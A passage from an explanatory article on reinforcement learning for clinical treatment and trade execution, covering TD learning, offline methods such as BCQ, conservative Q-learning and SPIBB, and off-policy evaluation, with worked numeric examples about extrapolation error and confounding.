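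0.90 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.60 − 0.90] = 0.87.

The agent learns from this patient before anyone knows whether the patient will live. If another stable patient then goes home, the estimate rises to 0.87 + 0.1 × [1 + 0 − 0.87] = 0.883.

Although each update corrects one guess with another, the corrections cancel out on average once the estimates are right. On 70% of mornings a stable patient goes home, and the gap is 1 − 0.961 = +0.039. On 10% the patient becomes unstable, and the gap is 0.686 − 0.961 = −0.275. Weighted by how often they occur, these gaps contribute about +0.0275 and −0.0275. The estimates keep fluctuating around the true values if the step size is constant, but converge to them if it shrinks at a suitable rate as visits accumulate.

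### The remaining cost of a sell order

In trading, the same methods can estimate the remaining cost of completing an order. *Reinforcement Learning for Optimized Trade Execution*, by Nevmyvaka, Feng and Kearns, studies orders of up to 10,000 shares in Amazon, Qualcomm and NVIDIA. One illustration divides 10,000 shares into four units of 2,500 and lets the program act every 30 seconds for two minutes. The paper measures cost against the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices at the start.

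Under one fixed schedule with those dimensions, the program sells 2,500 shares at each of the first three decision times unless the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices is unusually wide, which happens 20% of the time. At the fourth and last, it sells whatever is left of the 10,000 shares. Suppose that the cost per share is 1 cent when selling 2,500 shares at once, 2 cents for 5,000, 3 cents for 7,500 and 4 cents for 10,000, and that the price has no tendency to rise or fall in the meantime.

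The last row of the table below follows from these costs, and the other rows come from working backwards. For example, with two decision times and 5,000 shares left, the expected cost is 0.8 × ($25 + $25) + 0.2 × $100 = $60.

| Decision times left | 10,000 shares left | 7,500 left | 5,000 left | 2,500 left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $136 | – | – | – |
| 3 | $192 | $97 | – | – |
| 2 | $280 | $145 | $60 | – |
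| 1 | $400 | $225 | $100 | $25 |

A trading desk that didn't know these costs could learn the table from its own orders, but it would learn the entries for rare situations slowly. For example, the program reaches the last decision time with all 10,000 shares unsold on only 0.8% of orders.

Nevmyvaka and colleagues get round this by assuming, in training, that the program's orders don't affect what the market does next. They can then use any 30 seconds of past data to work out what would have happened with any number of shares and any amount of time left, so each 30 seconds helps to fill in the whole table. A year of data for one stock gave them about 45,000 two-minute periods. They used the table to find a better policy, but the method works equally well for valuing a fixed one. The assumption is reasonable for small orders in heavily traded shares, but becomes less so as orders grow.

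### Small samples and changing conditions

Averaging outcomes wastes information when a rare state leads to a common one. UMass' *Reinforcement Learning* (2011), a lecture on the same textbook, gives the example of a new state that leads to a familiar one. From the familiar state, 90% of runs end at −1 and 10% at +1, so it is worth −0.8. If the first run through the new state ends at +1, averaging gives the new state a value of +1. A model-based method gives it about −0.8, because it uses what the agent already knows about the familiar state. TD learning also moves the estimate towards −0.8.

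The advantage depends on the familiar state being the same for everyone in it. Suppose the ward starts to take transfers from another hospital, and all of them are stable by the second morning. From the start, a model-based estimate would give them a 96% chance of leaving alive. If transfers are frailer than other stable patients in some way that the ward doesn't record, that estimate is too high and will stay too high however many of them arrive. Averaging the transfers' own outcomes would eventually reveal the problem.

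The advantage can also be small. For 100 patients in the ward example, the model-based estimate for unstable patients has a standard error of about 0.13. Averaging has the same standard error to two decimal places, because both estimates depend on the same dozen or so patients.

A model-based method can fail when it has very few records. AIMA Exercises' *Reinforcement Learning* includes an exercise to show that an agent may learn transition probabilities under which its policy never reaches a terminal state. If the only unstable patient so far has been unstable on two successive mornings, the estimated chance of staying unstable is 100%. The equation then becomes V(unstable) = V(unstable), which is true for any value. Waiting until the patient's stay is over before solving the equations avoids this problem.

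TD learning needs less computation than the model-based method, but it usually learns more slowly and its estimates vary more. If the agent goes over the same fixed set of records repeatedly with a small enough step size, a table of TD estimates reaches the same values as the model-based method. For a hospital with a few hundred records and a handful of states, it makes sense to estimate the rates and solve the equations. TD learning is more useful when there are too many states to count.

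All three methods need a way to give old results less weight when conditions change. After 1,000 patients, each new result moves an ordinary average by only 0.1% of the gap between them, so a recent decline hardly shows. A constant step size gives recent patients more weight but makes the estimate less precise. If the agent averages outcomes with α = 0.1, the estimate is about as precise as an average of the last 19 patients. For stable patients, the standard error is then 0.045, which is larger than their risk of death. With α = 0.01, the estimate is as precise as an average of about 199 patients and the standard error falls to 0.014, but half the weight is still on results from before the latest 69 patients.

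The model-based method has a clear advantage here because it shows what changed. If the chance that an unstable patient dies overnight rises from 0.2 to 0.3, and the chance of staying unstable falls to 0.2, the value for stable patients drops only from 0.961 to 0.949, but someone looking at the rates could see that the trouble is among the unstable patients. The team could also discard the old counts for that state and keep the rest.

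### Prognosis, comparison and reserves

The most direct medical use is prognosis. Frost, Li and Harris (2024), in *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, used TD learning to predict deaths among intensive care patients under the care they actually received. They assigned death a value of 1 and survival 0, without discounting, so each predicted value is a risk of death. They trained a neural network on records of about 65,000 patients in Boston, adjusting each prediction toward the network's own prediction for the same patient at least 24 hours later. For comparison, they trained networks of the same design directly on whether patients had died within a set number of days.

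They scored the networks by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| Test | TD learning | Best directly trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Boston, death within 1 day | 0.874 | 0.901 |
| Boston, death within 28 days | 0.839 | 0.801 |
| Salzburg, death within 1 day | 0.865 | 0.871 |
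| Salzburg, death within 28 days | 0.788 | 0.692 |

TD learning was slightly worse than direct training at predicting deaths the next day and better at predicting later ones. Its advantage was largest on about 21,000 patients from a hospital in Salzburg that had supplied no training data. Frost and colleagues think the directly trained networks overfitted, since a patient's state today is of little use for predicting chance events three weeks later. This is good evidence for the method, but it comes from old records, and nobody used the predictions to treat patients. AUROC also measures only how well a network ranks patients by risk, so a network could score perfectly while predicting twice the true risk for every patient. That error would matter a great deal to a doctor talking to a family.

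Researchers can check predictions of this kind, which is an advantage over most of what reinforcement learning offers in medicine. Frost and colleagues point out that earlier intensive care projects used TD learning to predict results under a hypothetical policy, and those predictions are hard to verify unless someone uses the policy.

A hospital group could also compare two protocols that its wards already follow. If unstable patients on a second ward become stable with probability 0.6 and die with probability 0.1, and the other rates are the same, the values there are 0.980 for stable patients and 0.840 for unstable ones. Comparing state by state is fairer than comparing overall death rates, because one ward may admit more unstable patients. But the second ward's unstable patients may be less sick in ways the records don't show, and only random assignment would address that difference.

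To set reserves and loss limits, a trading firm needs to know how much costs vary as well as their average. The schedule above costs $136 on average, but 51% of orders cost $100 and about 10% cost $250 or more. A limit that stopped the program at $250 would stop about one order in ten when nothing was wrong. Price movements add far more variation. If the shares trade at $50, a random fall of 0.1% during the two minutes costs up to $500.

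Nevmyvaka and colleagues tested their tables on past NASDAQ data. There seems to be no public account of a trading firm learning such a table for a fixed policy in live use, although firms have little reason to publish one.

### Raising an alarm

Once the team knows what results to expect, it can watch for worse ones. *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the rewards of a fixed agent as a random process with no decisions left in it, so that a statistical test can detect a decline. Testing repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the weeks were independent, a weekly test with a 5% risk of a false alarm would have a 93% chance of raising at least one in a year. Rewards within one episode also depend on each other, so the paper sets the false-alarm rate by resampling instead of assuming independence.

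A common tool for this is the CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, which came from factory quality control. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) describes a version for deciding whether to keep a fund manager. After each period, the chart's level becomes

L = max[0, previous L − IR + (good IR + bad IR) / 2],

where IR, the information ratio, is the manager's return above a benchmark divided by how much that excess return varies. Results closer to those of a bad manager than a good one push L up, and good results push it down, but never below zero. The alarm sounds when L passes a threshold.

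For the ward, the chart could compare the learned death rate for stable arrivals, 3.9%, with twice that rate. Each death adds ln 2 = 0.69 to the running total, and each survivor subtracts 0.04. With the alarm set at 3, five deaths close together would set it off. False alarms come about once every 1,700 patients on average while the death rate stays at 3.9%. If the rate doubles, the alarm takes about 150 patients to go off, which is nearly four months at 40 patients a month. About six more patients would die in that time than at the old rate.

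Patients who arrive unstable need their own scores, based on their expected death rate of 31%. Otherwise, a rise in the share of unstable arrivals from 10% to 30% would cut overall survival from 93% to 88% and set off the alarm, even though the protocol worked as well as before. In Britain, NHS Blood and Transplant uses CUSUM charts to watch for rises in deaths at transplant centres.

An alarm is weak evidence of a lasting decline. When Morgan Stanley Investment Management applied its chart to fund managers' records from 1993 to 2020, 52.8% of the managers who triggered the alarm failed to improve over the next three years, which is barely better than chance. Further checks, mainly against managers with a similar style, raised the share of correct decisions to 59.5%. These are the company's own figures, and the results of choosing shares are much noisier than the cost of a sell order. Even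 so, a team should probably treat an alarm as a reason to investigate before it withdraws the policy.

### The actions nobody took

Passive learning will not show whether another protocol would save more patients, no matter how many the ward treats. If every unstable patient gets a vasopressor at once, the records contain no cases in which doctors waited. Survival without the early drug could be 60% or 80%, and the records would be the same.

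An estimate of how patients fare under the current policy is easily misread as advice on how to treat them. Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model, trained on hospital records, that rated pneumonia patients with a history of asthma as less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real because doctors sent those patients straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment more than made up for the extra danger. The low risk was correct as an estimate of outcomes under that policy, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatic patients home would have killed some of them.

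Doctors sometimes depart from protocols, and traders sometimes override their programs. These exceptions are the only direct evidence about actions the fixed policy would not take, but people usually make them for a reason. A doctor who withholds a vasopressor may have noticed that the patient already looks better, in which case that patient's survival is weak evidence of what would happen if other patients went without the drug.

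## Learning a new policy from past records

A ward that follows one strict protocol has records of only one treatment for each kind of patient. Most hospitals have more varied records because doctors disagree and habits change. A trading firm that has used several selling algorithms also has records of them all. Offline learning uses this variety to look for a better policy without trying anything new on a patient or in the market. Its main weakness is that the learner picks the action with the highest estimated value, which is often one that people rarely tried, so the estimate rests on few records.

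### Three doses

Suppose that 1,000 past patients were in the same state. Doctors gave 900 of them a low dose of a drug, 95 a medium dose and 5 a high dose. The true survival rates are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.60. The chance that all five patients on the high dose survive is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. If that happens, and the other two estimates are accurate, the records show survival rates of 0.80, 0.78 and 1.00. The learner then recommends the high dose for everyone, and about 400 of the next 1,000 patients die, compared with about 200 on the low dose.

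A learner usually compares many actions, which makes an 8% chance for each one more serious. If 20 such doses were each given to five patients, there would be an 80% chance that at least one had a perfect record.

A simple remedy is to subtract more from estimates based on fewer patients. Subtracting 1/√n, where n is the number of patients who received the dose, gives 0.77 for the low dose, 0.68 for the medium dose and 0.55 for the high dose, so the learner picks the low dose again. This penalty also counts against good treatments that few patients received. No dose given to fewer than 19 patients can beat the low dose, even if all of them survived.

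### Extrapolation error

The problem gets worse when treatment takes several steps. In Q-learning, the estimated value of today's action includes the estimated value of tomorrow's best action. If tomorrow's estimate is too high by chance, the error passes into today's estimate and then into yesterday's. A neural network also estimates values for actions that nobody has tried, and some of those estimates will be far too high.

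An agent that learns only from past records can overestimate the value of actions missing from those records. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018) named this *extrapolation error* in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. An agent that explores can correct an overestimate by trying the action, but an offline learner can't, so the error stays.

In experiments with a simulated one-legged robot, two agents trained with the same algorithm on the same data, but only one controlled the robot while the data was being collected. The other did much worse in every trial. In another test, all the data came from a skilled agent. The learner soon switched from the skilled agent's actions to others whose value it overestimated, and it failed to learn the task.

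*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found the same weakness in existing algorithms on Atari video games, where they scored below the policy that had produced their data. In *ALPACA*, a paper on a simulator for Alzheimer's treatment, Brady and Yeh (2026) still call extrapolation error the main way offline learning fails.

### Imitation and permitted actions

The most cautious approach is to imitate the behaviour policy. A program learns to predict what the doctor did in each state and then recommends that action. This avoids extrapolation error, but Shin, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *Treatment Stitching with Schrödinger Bridge for Enhancing Offline Reinforcement Learning* that imitation can only reproduce past decisions and may overlook better ones. If the recorded treatment was poor, an accurate imitation of it will be poor too.

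Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ). Its simplest form is ordinary Q-learning, except that in each state the learner may consider only actions that the records contain for that state. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that the resulting policy will be at least as good as the behaviour policy from any recorded state. The proof assumes that an action in a given state always has the same result and that the records follow each case to its end. The first assumption fails for patients. In the example, the records contain the high dose, so the simple rule would allow it.

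The version of BCQ for a short list of actions is stricter, dropping any action that is too rare compared with the most common one. A cut-off of 5% would remove the high dose, which is 0.6% as common as the low dose, and keep the medium one. A cut-off of 30% would leave only the low dose, reducing the method to imitation.

For continuous actions, such as the rate of an infusion, BCQ trains a second network to propose actions like those in the records. BCQ then adjusts each proposal slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value. It imitates the recorded actions if it uses one proposal and no adjustment, and approaches ordinary Q-learning as the number of proposals and the allowed size of the adjustments grow.

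In the robot tests, only BCQ matched or beat the behaviour policy on every task. Its advantage was clearest when the demonstrator was skilled but acted at random 30% of the time. In that case, BCQ did much better than the demonstrator, while imitation did poorly.

### Penalizing the values of unseen actions

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave every action available but lower the estimated values of those with little support. Training minimizes a *loss*, which in the commonest version is

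α × E[log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, a_rec)] + ½ × E[(Q(s, a_rec) − target)²].

Here E is the average over the records, a_rec is the action the doctor took, and the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The second term is the usual one and fits the estimates to the recorded results. In the first term, log Σ exp is a smooth approximation of the largest value in state s. Minimizing it pushes high values down, while subtracting Q(s, a_rec) pushes the values of recorded actions back up. α sets the strength of this penalty.

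With a single decision, the loss is smallest when

Q(a) = recorded survival − α × [p(a) / b(a) − 1],

where b(a) is the share of patients who received dose a, and p(a) is exp Q(a) divided by the sum of exp Q over all the doses. Dividing by b(a) makes the penalty large for rare doses. With α = 0.005, the values of the three doses become 0.80, 0.77 and 0.69, and the low dose wins. With α = 0.001 they are 0.80, 0.78 and 0.93, and the high dose still wins.

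Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy will, with high probability, be no higher than its true value. They also bound how much worse the learned policy can be than the behaviour policy, and this bound tightens as the number of records grows. The α needed for these guarantees depends on quantities that a hospital wouldn't know.

A large α makes the learner underrate any policy that differs much from past practice. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that the underestimate grows with the difference between the policy and past practice. In its tests on two simulated robots, conservative Q-learning did worse as the share of random actions in the records rose, probably because the penalty favours recorded actions, good or bad.

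It still handled mixed records far better than earlier methods. Kumar and colleagues tested it on a simulated two-legged walker, using records from a skilled policy and a random one. On a scale where 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert, it scored 91, while the best earlier method scored under 3. When all the records came from a skilled policy, plain imitation did about as well on two of the three simulated robots tested.

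### Implicit Q-learning

*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (2021) introduced a method that never asks for the value of an unrecorded action. It estimates the value V of a state from the recorded actions alone, by minimizing the average of

w × (Q − V)², where w = τ if Q is above V and 1 − τ if Q is below it.

With τ = 0.5, V is the ordinary average over the recorded actions. *HOFLON* (2025), a study of industrial process control, explains that as τ approaches 1, V approaches the best value that the recorded actions support. The learner uses V instead of the best Q for the next state, so it avoids overrating actions that aren't in the records.

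The learner then imitates the records, but weights each recorded action by exp(β(Q − V)), so that actions with better-than-usual results count for more. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) notes that a low β reproduces the behaviour policy, while a high β selects the action with the highest estimate.

This method gives no lower bound on the policy's performance and little protection against lucky results from actions that appear only rarely in the records. For the three doses, V is 0.799 with τ = 0.5, 0.807 with τ = 0.9 and 0.865 with τ = 0.99, although no dose saves more than 80% of patients. Lower values of τ avoid this inflation but keep V closer to the average of past practice, including its mistakes. The best value of τ is hard to guess. In *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023), a high τ cut the total score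 across a set of tasks by 16.2%.

### Keeping the old policy where records are thin

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017), known as SPIBB, lets the new policy change an action's probability in a given state only if the records contain that action in that state at least a minimum number of times. Otherwise, the new policy keeps the old policy's probability for that action. The learner can move the remaining probability to whichever well-recorded action looks best.

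With a minimum of 10, the high dose keeps its 0.5% of patients, and everyone else gets the low dose. Raising the minimum to 100 means the medium dose keeps its share too, so nothing changes. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant that can also stop using a rare action that looks bad. This variant did better in tests, but the safety proof covers only the original method.

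The proof shows that, with a probability the team chooses, the new policy will be worse than the old one by no more than a set margin. Raising the minimum count shrinks this margin but also leaves less room for improvement. The 2019 paper used a minimum of 10, which was the best compromise in its experiments. That would be a weak safeguard for patients because, by a standard bound, ten results give a survival rate only to within 0.43 either way with 95% confidence. Narrowing that to 0.05 takes about 740 results.

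SPIBB also needs the old policy's probabilities, which a hospital would have to estimate from the same records.

The table shows how many patients would truly survive if each method learned from the records of the three doses.

| Method | Cautious setting | True survival | Bolder setting | True survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None needed | 79.7% | – | – |
| BCQ | Cut-off of 5% | 80.0% | Cut-off of 0.5% | 60.0% |
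| Conservative Q-learning | α = 0.005 | 80.0% | α = 0.001 | 60.0% |
| Implicit Q-learning (τ = 0.9) | β = 10 | 79.1% | β = 100 | 60.0% |
| SPIBB | Minimum of 10 | 79.9% | Minimum of 5 | 60.0% |

The choice of setting matters much more here than the choice of method. If the high dose truly saved 95% of patients, the records could look the same, and the bolder settings would be right. None of the cautious settings would give that dose to more than 4% of patients. The team cannot tell from the five results whether the high dose is that effective.

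### Tests on simulated patients

Simulated patients let researchers measure how a learned policy actually performs, but only within the simulation. In *MedGym*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) built simulated sepsis patients from intensive care records. They trained a policy for each simulated patient by trial and error, then used it to generate the records from which the offline methods learned.

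The main outcome was an organ-failure score after 96 hours, where lower is better. On ten test patients, the policy that generated the records averaged 5.16. A version of conservative Q-learning with extra penalties for poorly supported states averaged 5.82, and Q-learning without such penalties averaged 7.81. When each method had to learn one policy for all patients, the averages were 7.06 and 9.34, respectively. The more cautious method did better in both cases, but neither matched the policy that generated the records.

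Wang and colleagues also simulated patients with dangerously low blood pressure. The cautious method kept pressure at or above the safe minimum 86% of the time, compared with 78% for a policy trained by trial and error. That difference could easily be due to chance, because there were only ten patients and they varied widely.

A learned policy's performance depends heavily on the amount of data. Shin and colleagues used a benchmark with eight simulated diseases, in which remission adds 64 points, an adverse event subtracts 64, and each treatment subtracts a small amount. Conservative Q-learning averaged 54.4 points with 131,072 treatment courses per disease and 15.8 with 1,024. Many hospitals would have fewer than 1,024 for a particular condition.

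They address this by joining old records to make new ones. The program looks for a patient who did badly and a patient who did well who were at some point in nearly the same state. It then joins the early part of the first patient's record to the later part of the second's. If no two states are close enough, it generates a short path to connect the records. This method raised the average from 15.8 to 40.1 with the small dataset, and from 54.4 to 58.1 with the large one. Adding records that a generative network had produced from scratch lowered the averages to 9.6 and 27.6.

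Stitching helps the learner combine what is already in the records, but it adds no new facts about how patients respond. It assumes that two patients who look alike at the point where their records are joined are alike in every way that matters, which is more plausible for simulated patients than for real ones.

### Insulin after heart surgery

Desman, Hong and colleagues (2025) used conservative Q-learning on real records in *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*. Their model, GLUCOSE, recommends an insulin dose every hour for the first day after surgery. It estimates the whole range of possible results for each dose as well as the average, because low blood sugar is rare but dangerous. The team also capped the dose at 10 units an hour. Only 2.29% of recorded doses were higher, so the cap kept the model out of a range where it had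 few examples.

The team trained 200 models on 5,228 patients and chose the one with the best estimated results on another 920. On those patients, the chosen model, GLUCOSE, had an estimated average reward of 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the doctors. That comparison is biased in the model's favor because the team used the same patients to choose it. On 649 patients from other hospitals, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02, so the model's advantage fell from 1.29 to 0.39.

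Part of the remaining advantage may come from the choice of reward. The paper defines appropriate control as a blood glucose level between 70 and 180 mg/dL, but the reward is highest between 140 and 180. A reading of 100 scores about −0.49, so doctors who aimed for lower readings would lose points. The doses did differ most near 140, where doctors had given about 6 units of insulin and GLUCOSE recommended about 2.

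Desman and colleagues also asked two endocrinologists to set doses for 20 of the patients using the full record. In the first hospital, GLUCOSE's doses differed from the endocrinologists' by an average of 0.90 units, while the treating doctors' doses differed by 1.97. For patients from the other hospitals, the differences were 1.90 and 2.24. This is useful evidence that the model's doses are sensible, but nobody received insulin on its advice, and the team says the model needs a prospective trial.

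### How the choice of actions changes a vasopressor policy

A team must also decide what counts as an action. In *Realistic CDSS Drug Dosing*, Zou, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained policies for two vasopressors in septic shock. Vasopressin was either on or off. For norepinephrine, they compared a continuous dose, a choice among 3, 5 or 10 dose ranges, and a step up or down from the current dose. Changing the dose in steps resembles what doctors do at the bedside and prevents sudden jumps.

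The table gives some of the results. The estimated gain is the network's own estimate of how much better its action is than the doctor's.

| Norepinephrine actions | α | Vasopressin on | Same norepinephrine choice as doctors | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 ranges | 0 | 96.3% | 26.4% | 0.265 |
| 5 ranges | 0.01 | 84.9% | 40.3% | 0.119 |
| Steps of up to 0.1 | 0 | 34.6% | 17.9% | 0.103 |
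| Steps of up to 0.1 | 0.0001 | 12.4% | 17.7% | 0.136 |
| Steps of up to 0.1 | 0.001 | 82.9% | 24.5% | 0.128 |
| Steps of up to 0.1 | 0.01 | 45.9% | 22.3% | 0.114 |

With five ranges, a stronger penalty brought the policy closer to the doctors and cut the estimated gain by more than half. This drop may not be a real loss, since overestimated values also raise the estimated gain. With steps, the share of time on vasopressin ranged from 12% to 83% as α changed, compared with 38.8% under the doctors, while the estimated gain hardly changed. A hospital could therefore get very different treatment from policies with almost the same estimated gain.

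Zou and colleagues report in their abstract that the new action designs more than tripled the expected improvement. The comparison is with a continuous dose, and the team set α to zero for it, which removes the protection against overrated actions.

### Why caution about rare actions is not enough

These remedies all deal with actions that have too few records. They don't help with confounding, in which something affects both the doctor's choice of action and the outcome.

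Suppose that 1,000 patients look identical in the records, but doctors can see that half are sicker. They give a strong treatment to 450 of the 500 sicker patients and to 50 of the others, and a mild treatment to the rest. The strong treatment saves 70% of the sicker patients and 96% of the others. The mild one saves 60% and 90%, so it is worse for both groups. Yet the records show 72.6% survival on the strong treatment and 87% on the mild one.

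Each treatment has 500 records, so subtracting 1/√n lowers both estimates by the same 0.045. BCQ permits both treatments, and SPIBB lets the learner give everyone the mild one, which would reduce survival from 79.8% to 75%. A hundred times as many records would shrink the penalty without correcting the mistake, and the result would appear more certain.

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, describe the same difficulty in intensive care, where a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick one may die despite the best care. They trained BCQ policies on records of 7,501 sepsis patients. Among survivors, the policies chose the same combination of fluid and vasopressor as the doctors only 25% to 28% of the time, even though BCQ stays within recorded actions.

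The GLUCOSE results are open to the same doubt. Patients spent the most time in the target range when their doctors happened to give the doses the model would have recommended. Those doses may have helped, but patients with steady blood sugar are also easier to dose, so doctors and the model would tend to agree about them anyway.

A trading firm is better placed if its old algorithm logged every input it used, because nothing outside the log can have influenced the algorithm's choices. This no longer holds if traders override the algorithm for reasons they don't record.

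## Estimating a treatment policy's value from patient records

Before doctors use a newly learned dosing policy, a hospital would like to know how many patients would survive under it, but all the hospital's records come from doctors who followed a different policy. *Off-policy evaluation* means using records made under one policy to estimate how well another would have done. Researchers give more weight to patients whose doctors happened to act as the new policy would, predict outcomes with a model, or combine the two methods.

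### Weighting the patients whose treatment matched

*Importance sampling* gives each patient a weight that reflects how much more likely the new policy was than the doctors to choose that patient's treatment:

w = product over all steps t of π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doc(aₜ | sₜ),

where π(a | s) is the probability that a policy takes action a in state s. With G for a patient's total reward and n for the number of patients, the estimated value of the new policy is

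V = (1/n) × Σ wG.

Suppose doctors give treatment B to 20% of patients in a given clinical state and A to the rest, and the new policy gives all of them B. A patient who got B has a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, and a patient who got A has a weight of 0. Survival counts as 1 and death as 0. If 200 of 1,000 patients got B and 170 of them lived, the estimate is 5 × 170 / 1,000 = 85%, which is the survival rate among patients who got B.

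The estimate is right on average if doctors sometimes take every action the new policy would take, the team knows how likely doctors were to choose each action, and the state includes everything that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome. A single estimate can still be far off. Among 100 patients, 25 might get B by chance instead of the expected 20. If 21 of them live, the estimate is 5 × 21 / 100, or 105% survival.

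*Weighted importance sampling* divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients:

V = Σ wG / Σ w.

In the example this gives 105 / 125 = 84%. The result can never fall outside the range of recorded outcomes. *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (Yu and Huang, 2023) describes this estimator as biased but consistent, so the bias fades as records accumulate. In small samples the bias pulls the estimate towards the doctors' results. With only one patient, the weight cancels out and the estimate is that patient's outcome, whatever the new policy recommends.

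### Ten patients out of 10,000

Each further decision multiplies the weight. If doctors chose the new policy's action half the time, a patient's treatment had a (1/2)¹⁰ chance, or 1 in 1,024, of matching the new policy for ten steps. Among 10,000 patients, about ten would match, and the other 9,990 would have a weight of zero. If eight of the ten survived, the estimated survival rate would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 44% to 97%. It would take nearly 7 million records to find 6,600 matching patients, the number needed per group to tell a 20% death rate from 22%.

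The table shows how many of 10,000 patients would follow a new policy throughout.

| Doctors chose the policy's action | 5 decisions | 10 decisions | 20 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 313 | 10 | 0.01 |
| 80% of the time | 3,277 | 1,074 | 115 |
| 95% of the time | 7,738 | 5,987 | 3,585 |

A policy that closely resembles current practice is therefore easy to evaluate, while one that promises a large change is hard.

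Patients usually have unequal weights, so a simple count of matching patients can mislead. The *effective sample size* corrects for this:

ESS = (Σw)² / Σw².

Ten patients with equal weights give an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 100 and 99 others have a weight of 1, the effective sample size is about 4, because that patient's outcome largely determines the result.

One way to raise this number is to evaluate a softened policy. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use one that takes its preferred action 90% of the time and otherwise chooses as the doctors would. In the ten-step example, this would raise the effective sample size from about 10 to about 26. But the team would then be evaluating a policy that leaves at least one decision to the doctors' habits for 65% of patients.

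Frequent rewards also help, because a reward at the third step depends only on the first three decisions, so only those have to match the policy's. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) points out that diabetes treatment could offer a reward at every step for keeping blood sugar in range. In sepsis, the outcome that matters is survival, which is known only at the end, so the whole sequence of decisions has to match.

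### Predicting outcomes with a model

The *direct method* avoids weights altogether. It estimates Q(s, a), the total reward to expect after taking action a in state s and following the new policy from then on. The value of the new policy is the average over patients of

V(s) = Σₐ π_new(a | s) × Q(s, a).

A common way to find Q is *fitted Q-evaluation*. The program starts with a guess and repeatedly refits Q(s, a) to the recorded reward plus γV(s′), where s′ is the next recorded state, until the estimates settle. This method uses every record, including those of patients whose doctors departed from the new policy partway through treatment, so the estimate varies much less. But the method depends on the model being right about actions doctors rarely took.

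Gottesman and colleagues show how far off a model's estimate can be. They learned a sepsis treatment policy from the records of 19,275 patients, of whom 21% died, and scored survival as +100 and death as −100, with later rewards counting for less. The doctors' policy was worth about 30 on this scale. The model estimated the new policy's value at about 70, which would require every patient to survive and stays to be roughly half as long.

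Some studies skip the separate evaluation and report the learner's Q-values from training. These tend to be too high because they come from a search for the highest estimate. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026), a study of stroke treatment, reports that across about 450 training runs, the Q-values were 5 to 131 times as large as the results of fitted Q-evaluation.

A *doubly robust* estimate starts with the model's prediction and uses the weighted records to correct it. For a single decision it is the average over patients of

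V(s) + w × [G − Q(s, a)].

Suppose the model predicts 90% survival on treatment B, but of the 200 patients in 1,000 who got B, 170 lived. The correction is 5 × 200 × (0.85 − 0.90) / 1,000 = −0.05, which lowers the estimate to 85%. If the team wrongly believes that doctors give B to 25% of patients instead of 20%, the weight is 4 instead of 5 and the estimate is 86%. The estimate is right on average if either the model or the doctors' probabilities are right, and if both are slightly wrong, the errors largely cancel.

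For a series of decisions, the program applies the same correction backwards from the last step:

Vₜ = V(sₜ) + ρₜ × [rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Q(sₜ, aₜ)],

where ρₜ is the ratio of the two policies' probabilities at step t. Small errors no longer stay small. If each ratio is 20% too low, the combined weight after ten steps is almost 90% too low, and little of the correction remains. Riachi and colleagues add that a doubly robust estimate also depends on the effective sample size, since it uses the same weights.

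### Confounding, and why agreement proves little

Confounding can bias the evaluation of a policy as well as the learning of one. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis have the same blood pressure and laboratory results, but 400 of them have mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that doctors notice but nobody records. Doctors start a vasopressor early for most of these 400 patients and wait with most of the others.

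| Patients | Early vasopressor | Survived | Waited | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin | 360 | 216 (60%) | 40 | 20 (50%) |
| Normal skin | 60 | 57 (95%) | 540 | 486 (90%) |
| All, as recorded | 420 | 273 (65%) | 580 | 506 (87%) |

Early treatment is better than waiting for both groups, but the records make it look much worse. If doctors always waited, 74% of these patients would actually survive, compared with the 78% who survived under the doctors' decisions.

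Every method above estimates survival at 87%, but the correct figure is 74%. Importance sampling reaches 87% by giving each of the 580 patients who waited a weight of 1/0.58, and the weighted form and a model fitted to the records produce the same estimate. The doubly robust correction is zero because the model already matches the records. The effective sample size is 580, so that check does not detect the error. If nurses had recorded the mottling, the team could have estimated survival separately for patients with and without it and reached the correct figure.

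The methods agree because they all assume that two patients with the same recorded state differ only by chance. Zhao recommends treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic, because agreement cannot test an assumption they share. Disagreement is more informative, because it shows that at least one estimate is wrong. Gottesman and colleagues note that no statistical test can confirm that the records include every confounder. People who know the disease and the ward have to judge whether they do.

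### The AI Clinician

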